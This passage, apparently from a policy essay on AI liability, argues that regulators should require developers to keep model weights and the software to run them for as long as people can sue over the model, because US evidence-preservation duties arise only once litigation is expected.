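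The developer also has to keep the model, because a lawsuit may begin years after an injury. US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence, but the duty to preserve it generally begins only when the party should expect litigation. By then the developer may have deleted the weights, so nobody could repeat the analysis. A regulator who accepts an internal finding should require the developer to store the weights, and software that can run them, for at least as long as people can sue over the model.
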